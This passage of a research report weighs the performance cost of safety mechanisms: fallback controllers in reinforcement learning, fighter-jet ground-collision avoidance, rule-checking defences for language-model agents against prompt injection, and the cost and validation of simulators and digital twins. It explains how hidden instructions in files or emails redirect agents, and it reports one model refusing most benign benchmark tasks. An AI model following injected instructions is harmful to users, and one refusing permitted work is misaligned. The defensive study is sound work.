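| Fallback, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Fallback, agent learns from the corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Agents trained with penalties hardly ever needed the fallback and docked almost equally often with or without it. Agents trained with the fallback but without penalties also docked often, but they broke the speed limit on about two thirds of steps when the fallback was absent, so a good docking rate doesn't show that an agent behaves safely.

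Agents can also come to depend on the fallback. With a different monitor, which simulates the fallback's path before each decision, agents trained without penalties docked in 92% of tests when the fallback was available and 34% when it was not. The results varied between agents that differed only in their random starting values. Across the experiments, agents learned most reliably when engineers had defined in advance the states from which a Simplex fallback could recover. Filters based on barrier functions restricted exploration more.

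Hamilton and colleagues also re-ran published comparisons between safe and ordinary learning methods. Many had given the safe method easier starting conditions or more careful tuning, and removing these differences eliminated almost all the claimed advantages. Similar differences could affect the results for drones, rovers and aircraft above, which come from the teams that designed the systems.

A fallback can improve performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Without the fallback, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart. But when the researchers fixed the pendulum's waiting time in advance, the fallback overrode the controller on 80.6% of steps.

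### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

US Air Force F-16s have used a system much like Simplex since September 2014. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides the monitor and the fallback. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

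*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes software that continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. The software compares this path with a digital map of the terrain ahead. If the path touches the terrain, the software carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

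The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the mission, and only then to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. A guaranteed-safe system would put the safety limit first and accept the lost performance.

Experience with earlier equipment explains this order. The F-16 had already had six manual warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Air Force Magazine reports that the systems often annoyed pilots with early warnings, which pilots ignored or switched off. A more cautious monitor can therefore provide less protection if its users can disable it, as F-16 pilots can.

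In test flights, pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground, so the designers set Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. By then the pilot could no longer recover unaided, but the computer still could. The aircraft therefore spends very little time in fallback, and the main performance loss comes from nuisance activations, which can ruin an attack run even if they last only seconds.

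The evidence that such a system can avoid nuisance activations is good but limited. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that an experimental version for light aircraft had few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, which is too little flying to measure rare errors.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Before the system entered service, the Air Force projected that it would save 10 people, 14 F-16s and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet, according to DefenceTalk. Both counts of pilots saved already exceed that projection.

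Development took about 25 years across several programmes. Engineers demonstrated the system on a standard F-16 in 1998, but the hardware upgrades it needed were then too expensive. Upgrades made for other reasons between 2000 and 2005 later allowed them to install it as software. Older F-16s with analogue flight computers still needed new processor boards. Griffin and colleagues projected that fitting these aircraft would pay for itself in 2.5 to 5.5 years, depending on how many the Air Force modified.

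## Language-model agents held to formal rules

A language-model agent acts by calling *tools*, which are software functions for tasks such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file. Each call has a name and a list of arguments, so a small program can check the call against written rules before it takes effect, much as a shield checks the actions of a trained controller.

These rules mainly address *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads. The model receives this text together with the user's request and may follow the hidden instructions instead. Training makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

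### One request, step by step

An unprotected agent asked to "email this file to my accountant" looks up the accountant, reads the file and then decides what to do next, so any instructions in the file can influence that decision.

One protection is a list of permissions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that checks every call against such a list and blocks anything the list does not allow. For this request, a language model might write a policy *P* that lets the agent search the contacts, read the named file and send email. When the agent finds the accountant's address, the model can propose a new policy *P′* that allows email only to that address. An automated solver then tests whether

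*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. If the test succeeds, the new policy takes effect automatically. If the new policy would allow anything more, somebody has to approve it, although users can also set the system to accept or refuse all such requests. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Permissions of this kind do not control what goes into the email. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. Before the email goes out, a program can check two conditions:

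- only trusted data influenced the choice of action and recipient
- every recipient may read everything in the message

If the user, her accountant and her business partner may all read the file, the program allows the email. If the agent adds a note based on a document that only the user and her lawyer may read, the user becomes the only person allowed to read the email, so the program blocks it.

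To meet the first condition, FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. It stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. If the user wants a summary, an isolated model with no tools reads the text and puts the summary in another variable.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that makes the separation stricter. The planning model receives only the request and writes a complete program to find the accountant's address, read the file and send the email. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Text in the file cannot add a step, because the program is complete before the interpreter opens the file.

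### What the rules guarantee

Each system rules out a specific class of actions. CaMeL prevents an agent from taking any action that is not in its program, and Progent prevents an agent's permissions from expanding without approval. CapLite (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), designed for small models, never sends an email to an address that the user has not stated or confirmed. If the user asked it to email "my accountant", CapLite would ask the user to confirm the address.

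These guarantees hold even if the language model misbehaves, but they depend on a trusted base that includes the checking code, the tool descriptions and any labels or rules. If the agent's own model writes the rules, its mistakes become part of that base. Xu and colleagues tested Progent with 15 models, and the policies written by 14 of them let at least one attack through. Larger models did not write safer policies. CapLite avoids this problem by deriving its rules from the tool descriptions with a fixed procedure. Human review also helps. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% when it accepted every policy change automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the policies.

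Rules of this kind do not ensure that a permitted action is wise. The agent can still send the accountant last year's file, and CapLite does not limit the message's content. Costa and colleagues describe a test in which the user asked an agent to change a password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The agent broke no rule when it judged a payment suspicious because it was large, without reading the description, and changed the password.

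### What CaMeL costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) accounts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for teams of agents by dividing the tools among specialist agents. Unprotected models did about as well on this version as on the original. Protecting each agent separately did not protect the whole team, so the paper also introduces multi-CaMeL, which adds rules for messages between agents. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

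| Model | Unprotected | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 24% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, and GPT-4.1 lost 68%. Fable 5's figures are low because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, which perhaps resembled a security test. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. In a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 9% and Fable 5 lost 23%, so stronger models tend to lose less, but not consistently. These runs used no rules about who may read what, so the loss comes from having to plan in advance and keep data separate from instructions.

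CaMeL also uses more compute. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without protection. In Leike's terms, that is a performance tax of roughly 180%, before counting the failed tasks. Both CaMeL and FIDES also require some extra development work. CaMeL's planner has to know in advance what each tool will return, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added that information to every tool description. FIDES needs labels for all its data.

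Whether CaMeL is worth the lost performance depends on how likely attacks are to succeed against the unprotected model. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the test without protection, so on this benchmark CaMeL reduced its performance without making it measurably safer. The guarantee matters for attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested.

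### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. If a document shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program.

FIDES has a similar difficulty. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the rules block payments once the agent has read an untrusted file. These failures are by design, because the rules cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an unprotected agent. Averaged over the four settings, success fell from 84% to 50%. An ordinary agent under the same rules, without variables to hide data in, averaged 42%.

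Costa and colleagues propose a way to make some of these tasks possible again. For example, when a user asks the agent to email a file to the accountant only if it is an invoice, the isolated model can be limited to answering yes or no. The planning model then receives one bit of information, which is very unlikely to carry an instruction, so a policy can allow the planning model to act on the answer.

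Planning in advance is much harder when the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, because they had to handle cookie notices, failed clicks and unexpected pages. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Foerster and colleagues also had to leave out rules about data, because the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

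### Several systems on the same models

Most published results use different models, so they are of little use for judging which system has the smallest penalty. Xu and colleagues ran five systems on AgentDojo with the same 15 models, and the figures for tasks and tokens are averages over those models. Like Progent and CaMeL, IPIGuard and DRIFT enforce something that the agent's model writes, which for IPIGuard and DRIFT is mainly a plan of tool calls.

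| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 28,000 | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 63,400 | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 60,500 | 435 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 28,100 | 214 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 17,100 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 93,700 | 20 |

The systems that stopped nearly all attacks also completed the fewest tasks. CapLite used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent but completed less than half as many tasks. The comparison puts CaMeL at a disadvantage because 13 of the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer and many struggled to write programs that ran. Xu and colleagues did not test FIDES.

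Delay also varies between systems. On AgentDojo, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that an agent took 1.2 times as long to run with Progent as with no protection, and 7.3 times as long with DRIFT. Checking a tool call against a rule takes very little time, so most of the delay probably comes from extra calls to language models.

### Checking only when the stakes justify it

An agent may have stored the accountant's address months ago, and the address may have changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that whether to check it again should depend on what the agent is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that the address is wrong, θ the harm from using a wrong address, *c* the cost of a check and κ the cost of not sending the email. If the check is always accurate, then

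- sending without checking has an expected cost of *p*θ
- checking first has an expected cost of *c* + *p*κ

Suppose *p* is 5%, *c* is 0.2 and κ is 1. The average loss from checking is 0.25, so checking is worthwhile only if θ is above 5. The agent should send a newsletter without checking the address, but check it before sending tax records. If the check is unreliable and the possible harm is large enough, the agent should decline without checking, because even a confirmation would leave too much risk.

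Wang and colleagues built a gate that estimates these quantities and decides again after each check. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, after making many of the agent's memories outdated.

| Method | Cases with an approved action | Tasks completed | Runs with harm | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 0 |
| Check everything | 62.7% | 74.6% | 28.0% | 1.98 |
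| Gate | 44.2% | 73.9% | 7.0% | 1.22 |

The gate spent 38% less on checks than a policy of checking everything and completed almost as many tasks. It allowed every safe action, but its approval rate was low because about two thirds of the agent's first proposals would have been harmful. More harm remained when everything was checked, probably because some checks were unreliable or unavailable, and the gate withholds approval when the remaining risk is too high. The harm that remained with the gate came from errors in planning or in understanding the request, not from outdated memories.

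A simplified version of the gate performed worse in AppWorld, another simulated environment. It approved actions in 57% of cases and cut the cost of checks by 63% compared with checking everything. Compared with always acting, it reduced harm from 19.5% to 10.0% of runs, but also reduced task completion from 35.5% to 28.0%. It blocked about 29% of safe actions, and actions it approved caused harm in 7.9% of cases. Unlike CaMeL's rules, the gate relies on estimated probabilities, so although it approved no harmful actions in ToolSandbox, it cannot guarantee that it never will.

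### How many retries to expect

When a checker rejects a model's program, plan or proof, the model has to try again, and each attempt costs tokens. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, calculate how many attempts to expect when a model writes verified software. The work passes through four stages:

1. The model writes the code.
2. The code compiles.
3. The model finds loop invariants, facts that remain true each time a loop repeats.
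4. An automated solver completes the proof.

The model works through four stages, repeating each one until it succeeds. Each attempt succeeds with probability δ, so a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and all four take 4/δ. If δ is 0.5, the expected total is eight attempts.

Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 simulated trials matched this formula closely. The simulations drew the number of attempts from the same probability distribution used to derive the formula, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show that real models behave this way.

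The formula is sensitive to its assumption of a constant success rate. Suppose δ is 0.9 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the expected number of attempts is about 22 instead of eight. If the model can never solve some of the tasks, the expected number is infinite. The number also depends on which stage the model returns to after a failure. A failed proof may show that the code is wrong, and if every failure sent the model back to the first stage, a δ of 0.5 would mean 30 attempts on average.

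In practice, failures also tend to repeat within a run. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL allowed up to ten rounds of repair, yet one model still had no working program in 68% of runs. If each round had independently had a 30% chance of success, all ten would have failed in less than 3% of runs.

The bound still holds if δ is the lowest success rate at any stage, whatever happened in earlier attempts, but developers rarely know that number. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that success rates often change in practice, and suggest monitoring them and resetting the model's context when the rates fall. Developers can also cap the number of attempts, which limits the run-time overhead but increases the performance loss, because the system abandons some tasks it might eventually have completed.

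## What digital twins and simulators have cost to build

Shields, fallback controllers and robust policies all rely on a world model. In most experiments with them, the researchers designed the world themselves, so an accurate model took them very little work. For a real electrical transformer or reactor, somebody has to build the model and find out how far it can be trusted.

Engineers have built simulators and digital twins for decades. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. The cost of building these tools is the closest analogy for the cost of a trustworthy world model. The figures below come from two US government programmes, one for nuclear weapons and one for power reactors, so they are a narrow basis for predicting the cost of other models.

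### What there is to pay for

A model of the battery and its transformer would involve five kinds of expense. Engineers need equations for how the transformer heats up, and code to solve them. They need measurements, such as the transformer's temperature under known loads, to set the constants in those equations. They need computers to run the model. They have to connect the electrical part to a weather forecast and a model of household demand, which may use different time steps. They also need staff who know transformers well enough to notice when an answer is wrong.

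Official budgets only partly separate these items. The weapons programme's budget has headings for codes, physical models and computers, but it spreads staff and integration costs across all of them.

### Simulating nuclear weapons

The United States carried out over 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. It then needed another way to decide whether ageing weapons were still safe and reliable, and whether replacement parts would work. The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, now the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC), started in fiscal year 1996 to provide simulations for this purpose.

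GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, put the initiative's expected cost at about $5.2 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2004. Software and infrastructure accounted for $3.94 billion, computers for $776 million, new buildings for $251 million, work at universities for $218 million and coordination for $60 million. Computers and buildings together made up about a fifth of the total. The share for code alone is unclear, because "infrastructure" included networks, data storage and equipment for displaying results.

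The Department of Energy's estimate of spending up to fiscal year 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion in 1995 to $2.9 billion in 1999. It rose partly because the task changed. The first plan assumed a thousandfold increase in computing power to support the existing methods. When the government decided to seek a treaty banning all nuclear tests, the department raised the target to a hundred-thousandfold increase.

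The department had also overlooked some of the work. It planned for three laboratories to share one large computer, then bought a second because the technology for using the first one remotely was not ready. The two machines together cost almost $220 million. In its early plans, the department also underestimated the difficulty of displaying three-dimensional results in a form that weapons designers could use. That work later required more than $87 million over six years.

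Nobody could say which parts of the programme had gone over budget, because the department tracked spending by laboratory and broad category instead of by project. Integration caused delays that the records did not show. At Sandia, one of the three laboratories, a common framework for all the simulation software was six months late and held up other projects, although it was recorded as meeting most of its milestones. Managers had set no milestones for some important tasks.

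Later figures show that the expense did not end once the first simulators worked. GAO reported in 2010 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons, had committed about $1.7 billion to classified supercomputing over fiscal years 2007 to 2009. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives $866 million for ASC in fiscal year 2026, divided as follows:

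| Part of ASC | Millions of dollars, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation codes | 181.9 | 21.0% |
| Models of physical and engineering processes | 109.5 | 12.6% |
| Verification and validation | 74.5 | 8.6% |
| Computers and system software | 258.6 | 29.9% |
| Computing facilities and user support | 221.5 | 25.6% |
| Work for the intelligence agencies | 20.0 | 2.3% |

Computing now takes more than half of ASC's budget, and a single machine can be a large part of that. The NNSA signed a $600 million contract for El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. ASC has cost very roughly $20 billion since 1996, without adjusting for inflation, if annual spending since 2004 has stayed between its 2007–2009 level and its 2026 level. This estimate is an extrapolation from a few years' figures.

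### The measurements cost more than the simulator

ASC's budget excludes most of the experiments that supply its data. Two neighbouring programmes, which together cost about twice as much as ASC, carry these out. Assessment Science, which received $976 million in 2026, measures how plutonium and other materials behave and runs experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Inertial Confinement Fusion, which received $829 million, operates giant lasers and other machines that briefly create conditions like those inside an exploding weapon.

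That ratio overstates the cost of data for the simulators, because both programmes also serve other purposes, such as testing new materials for production. But treating ASC's budget as the full price of a world model would leave out a very large expense.

Even this total excludes the cost of the most valuable data, which came from the old nuclear tests. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that designers calibrated their codes by adjusting them until they matched the test results. The codes still depend heavily on this calibration. They are not predictive outside the range of the data, and may be invalid if a weapon's design, manufacture or age changes. Bigger computers let engineers calculate more of the physics directly, but simulating every relevant process in full detail is not yet possible.

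The same report shows how a model can be accurate in one respect and poor in another. An early theory of detonation treats the explosion as a thin front moving at a fixed speed. For explosive gases, it often predicts this speed to within 1–2%, but later experiments found that its predictions of other quantities, including the pressure at the front, were off by 10–15%. Measuring only the speed would not have revealed the error in the pressure. Adding chemical reactions and heat flow to the theory exposed more of its deficiencies. Weapons use solid explosives, which are harder to study because they are opaque.

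GAO found that the department wanted the new simulations ready by 2004 largely because many of the designers with experience of real tests were close to retirement. The department needed these designers to compare the simulations' results with what they remembered from the tests and recognise mistakes. A company modelling a new kind of system might have no such experts to hire.

The programme has had successes. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) reports that engineers used simulations to design the B61-12 bomb to fit the F-35 fighter well before the aircraft was available, and that later flight tests confirmed the simulations' accuracy. This is the programme's account of its own work, but predictions made before a test are stronger evidence than a code adjusted to match old results. However, these predictions concerned how a bomb behaves on an aircraft, which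 engineers can test, unlike a nuclear explosion.

Weapons simulation is the best precedent guaranteed-safe AI has for relying on a model when the dangerous experiment is off limits. It also suggests that such a model is hardest to justify when nobody has ever run the experiment. An AI developer modeling the release of a new pathogen, for example, would have no data from earlier releases to calibrate the model against.

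### Simulating power reactors

The Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL) had a smaller task. It began in 2010 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with partners from industry and universities, and built software to simulate the ordinary water-cooled reactors used in power stations. The simulations were meant to help operators decide whether a reactor could safely produce more power or get more energy from its fuel.

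CASL received a first award of $122 million over five years. World Nuclear News' *Federal funding for reactor modelling initiative* reports a renewal of $121.5 million for another five years, which still depended on annual approval by Congress. The awards total $243.5 million, or about $24 million a year, although actual spending may have differed. ASC's 2026 budget is about 36 times that annual figure.

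Part of the difference is scope. CASL planned to focus first on the core and vessel of one reactor type, and to connect its models of them to existing software for the rest of the plant. Its award also required it to build on existing simulation tools, so the $243.5 million paid for improving and connecting models that others had already paid to develop. That figure may also leave out some computing costs, since Idaho National Laboratory ran some of the work on its own supercomputer.

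The project ended in 2020. Its final report, CASL (2020), describes the VERA software suite as already widely deployed, and R&D World reports that the consortium handed VERA over to industry with tools and support.

This makes CASL the more encouraging analogy. The physics of reactors is well studied, and many reactors are similar enough to share a simulator. If each of the roughly 90 reactors operating in the United States used the software, the awards would come to about $2.7 million per reactor, not counting the cost of fitting the model to each plant. Batteries could also share a model, because the same equations describe every transformer. The measurements would be harder to share, since each transformer has its own age, wiring and load.

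The figures for the two programmes are not directly comparable, because they cover different things:

| Programme and period | Amount | Kind of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons simulation, 1996–2004 | $5.2 billion | Estimate made in 1999 | Software, computers, buildings and university research, but not the main experiments |
| Classified supercomputing for weapons, 2007–2009 | $1.7 billion | Money committed | Supercomputing programme |
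| Weapons simulation, 2026 | $866 million | Approved budget | Software, computers, facilities and some research, but not the main experiments |
| Reactor simulation, 2010–2015 | $122 million | Award | Research and software, building on existing tools |
| Reactor simulation, 2015–2020 | $121.5 million | Award, subject to yearly approval | Further research, software and deployment |

### Models of the Earth, cities and roads

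Many proposed uses of guaranteed-safe AI would require models of systems much more open than weapons and reactors, which are closed and have known parts.

Destination Earth is the European Union's attempt to build digital twins of the planet. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) builds the twins, the European weather satellite organisation EUMETSAT supplies a data store, and the European Space Agency runs the platform through which people use the system. EUMETSAT dates the project's launch to 2022. A second phase began in June 2024, and ECMWF's *Phase three of Destination Earth confirmed* (2026) describes a third, from June 2026 to June 2028.

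According to Science|Business, the first two phases produced one twin for adapting to climate change and another for extreme weather, with help from more than 100 partner organisations. They also produced software that runs both twins on supercomputers belonging to a separate European body. Integration is therefore a large part of the project, and a budget for the twins alone could leave out the supercomputers.

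ECMWF's *Third phase of Destination Earth confirmed* (2026) explains that national and European authorities can use the twins to explore "what if" scenarios and prepare for floods or heatwaves. Forecasters can compare each weather prediction with what happens a few days later, but they have no such check for a scenario for the 2060s. The project is a good analogy for a world model that helps people plan, but proving that an AI system's actions will not cause a flood requires much more certainty than preparing for a likely one.

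City twins such as Virtual Singapore, a three-dimensional digital model of the city-state, provide few guarantees despite their broad coverage. A model of the shapes of buildings can show which roofs get the most sun or where a new tower would cast a shadow, but not whether the transformer in a basement will overheat. The cost of mapping a whole city is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a safety guarantee, which may need detailed measurements of a few critical parts and almost nothing about the rest.

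Simulators for self-driving cars have to model how other people behave. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, tests its software on simulated roads as well as real ones. The simplest kind of driving simulation replays a recording of real traffic with the new software in control of one car. If that car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the car behind still follows its recorded path and may hit it. To avoid this, the simulator has to predict how the driver behind would have reacted, which can't be worked out from physics.

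A simulator can also become less accurate if drivers learn to bully self-driving cars, even when the cars, roads and code stay the same. This problem would be worse in simulators for AI systems that negotiate or trade.

### Learned world models

A newer approach is to train a neural network on video and other recordings to predict what will happen after a given action, then use it as a simulator. Developers don't have to draw each street or write equations for each object, so a learned model can be a much cheaper way to generate varied scenes, including snowstorms and other conditions that test cars rarely encounter.

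A simulated scene can look real and still be wrong in ways that matter for safety. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 7 m/s² on a damp road needs 28.6 metres to stop. If the learned model implicitly uses 8 m/s², the simulated car stops in 25 metres. Few viewers would notice the difference in a video, but the real car would hit a pedestrian standing 27 metres away, whom the simulated car would miss.

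A model can get the frequency of events wrong even if every scene it generates is perfect. If pedestrians step into the road once in 10,000 crossings, but the model generates this only once in 100,000, an estimate of the collision rate could be ten times too low. No single clip would reveal the mistake, so convincing videos are not enough to show that the model is accurate.

A safety guarantee needs an error bound (a justified limit on how far the model's predictions can be from reality), and visual realism does not provide one. Learned models are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the car crashes in a generated scene, engineers can check whether the scene is possible and, if it is, fix the software. If the car never crashes, they learn much less, because the model may never have generated the dangerous scene.

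Engineers can also combine the two approaches. A learned model could generate the camera images while explicit equations govern how the cars move. Engineers could then bound the braking distance without relying on the network to model physics correctly. They would still need separate evidence that the software detects pedestrians as well in real images as in generated ones.

### What AI coding agents could save

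AI agents now write a great deal of software, so they may well make simulators cheaper to build. The ASC budget, 21% of which goes to simulation codes, gives a rough idea of the possible savings. If agents did that work for a tenth of the cost and nothing else changed, the programme would cost 19% less. The saving would be 6% if the total included the two experimental programmes. Cutting the cost of the physical models by 90% as well would raise these savings to 30% and 10%.

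This calculation is illustrative and could be too pessimistic. Agents might also choose more informative experiments or write code that needs less computing. The savings could be larger for a model such as the battery's, which needs no supercomputer or giant laser.

The Department of Energy is already paying for AI in the weapons programme. A separate law provided $106 million, and the department has asked for another $30 million in 2027, partly to speed up design, manufacturing and certification. It expects to move several pilot projects into early use. The department has not budgeted for cheaper code, though. It plans to increase spending on simulation codes from $182 million in 2026 to $200 million in 2031, or about 2% a year. AI may still be helping, because the laboratories could use any time saved to build more detailed simulations.

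Measuring how much agents save would require two teams to build the same simulator, one with agents and one without, and to continue until both models predicted new measurements equally well. Counting only the time until the code runs would favour the agents, because it leaves out the experiments and the search for errors. Ilya Sergey's fourfold or fivefold saving with Claude is a poor substitute for this test because he was writing a proof, which he could check within minutes using a proof checker. A simulator's developers may have to wait for a hot summer to learn whether their model of an electrical transformer is right.

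## Validating a world model and keeping it current

A simulation of the battery's transformer can run without errors and still predict the wrong temperature. Before anyone relies on it for a safety proof, engineers have to find out how far off its predictions could be, and they have to keep checking as the transformer ages.

### Correct code, accurate predictions and fitness for a decision

Engineers who build simulations use "verification" in a narrow sense. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (US National Academies, 2024) defines it as checking that a program correctly solves the model's equations. A program with the right equations can fail this check if, for example, it calculates the transformer's temperature only once an hour and misses a twenty-minute peak.

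*Validation* means checking how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. A program might solve the heat equations perfectly but use a new transformer's cooling rate for one whose cooling fins are clogged with dust.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on the decision. A model accurate to within five degrees may be good enough to plan when to replace the transformer, but not to run it two degrees below its limit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a model can contain enough information to predict reward and still omit information required by a safety rule. A battery model could predict trading income almost exactly without representing the transformer's temperature.

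### How much evidence a decision needs

NASA wrote its standard for simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current edition, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), requires more rigour the worse the consequences of a wrong decision would be and the more the decision depends on the model, with five levels for each. If the model is the only evidence, its influence is "controlling", and the standard's requirements clearly apply in full once a mistake could cause even moderate harm. If engineers also have ample test data from the real system, the model's influence is negligible, and managers can decide how far to follow the standard even when a mistake could kill someone.

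If the operator had no test data, a safety proof for the battery would give the model controlling influence, and a risk of severe damage to the transformer would call for full compliance. If the operator had limited test data on this transformer and ample data from similar ones, the model's influence would fall to moderate and compliance would be at the managers' discretion.

NASA also grades how well engineers have validated a model:

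| Level | Evidence that the model matches reality |
|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match measurements of the real system in its operating environment, across its whole operating range |
| 3 | All important outputs match measurements of the real system in a representative environment, across much of its operating range |
| 2 | Some important outputs match measurements of a similar system, at points within the operating range |
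| 1 | The concept is sound and suits the problem |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

For levels 2 to 4, results from a more detailed model that has itself reached the same level can replace measurements. The top level is realistic for a model of an electrical transformer that engineers can heat in a laboratory. Reaching it is much harder for a model of a pandemic or a financial crash, because nobody can safely take measurements across the whole range.

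V&V 40, a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), uses the same two questions. CMAC's *Conduct Risk Assessment (Model Risk)*, guidance for modellers, explains that the resulting risk should determine how credible a model must be and how much checking it needs. V&V 40 does not set that amount of checking. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes it as a framework for engineering judgement, not a step-by-step guide or a quantitative method. According to NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, the committee behind V&V 40 thought each organisation should be responsible for determining its own risk.

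So neither standard provides the numerical error bound that a safety proof needs. They specify how thoroughly engineers should look for errors, but a model can pass every review and still be off by an unknown amount.

### How flight simulators stay qualified

Flight simulators are routinely validated because pilots can earn official credit for training in them. The US regulation *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (eCFR, 2006) requires the simulator's operator to submit flight-test data from the aircraft's manufacturer. A qualified pilot must also fly all the relevant tasks in the simulator and confirm that it handles like the aircraft within the normal operating range.

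The operator must then repeat the objective tests every year and complete a working check within the 24 hours before any use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also conducts its own periodic evaluations. For one class of simpler training devices, the first takes place within six months and later ones every 12 months, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations.

If a part breaks, nobody may use the simulator for tasks that need that part, and the operator normally has 30 days to repair it. The operator must notify the FAA of changes that affect how the simulator flies. A simulator moved to another site, however near, automatically loses its qualification until the FAA re-evaluates it or decides that re-evaluation is unnecessary.

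New aircraft have little flight data, so the FAA can approve their simulators using predictions backed by a limited set of flight tests. This interim approval normally expires after two years. A similar rule could let an AI system start work with a provisional world model, but the risk would be greater. A pilot who trains on a slightly inaccurate simulator learns a bad habit that an instructor may notice, whereas an AI system could act on a faulty model within seconds.

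### Small errors over many steps

A safety proof needs to allow for the model's errors, and these add up over time. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two descriptions of the world give to any event. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution for the next step is within *e* of the real one in total variation. The probability of harm over *T* steps can then differ from the model's prediction by at most

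*Te*.

To see why, we can imagine running the model and the real system side by side, with their random events matched as closely as possible. At each step they diverge with probability at most *e*, so they diverge within *T* steps with probability at most *Te*. If they never diverge, harm occurs in both or in neither.

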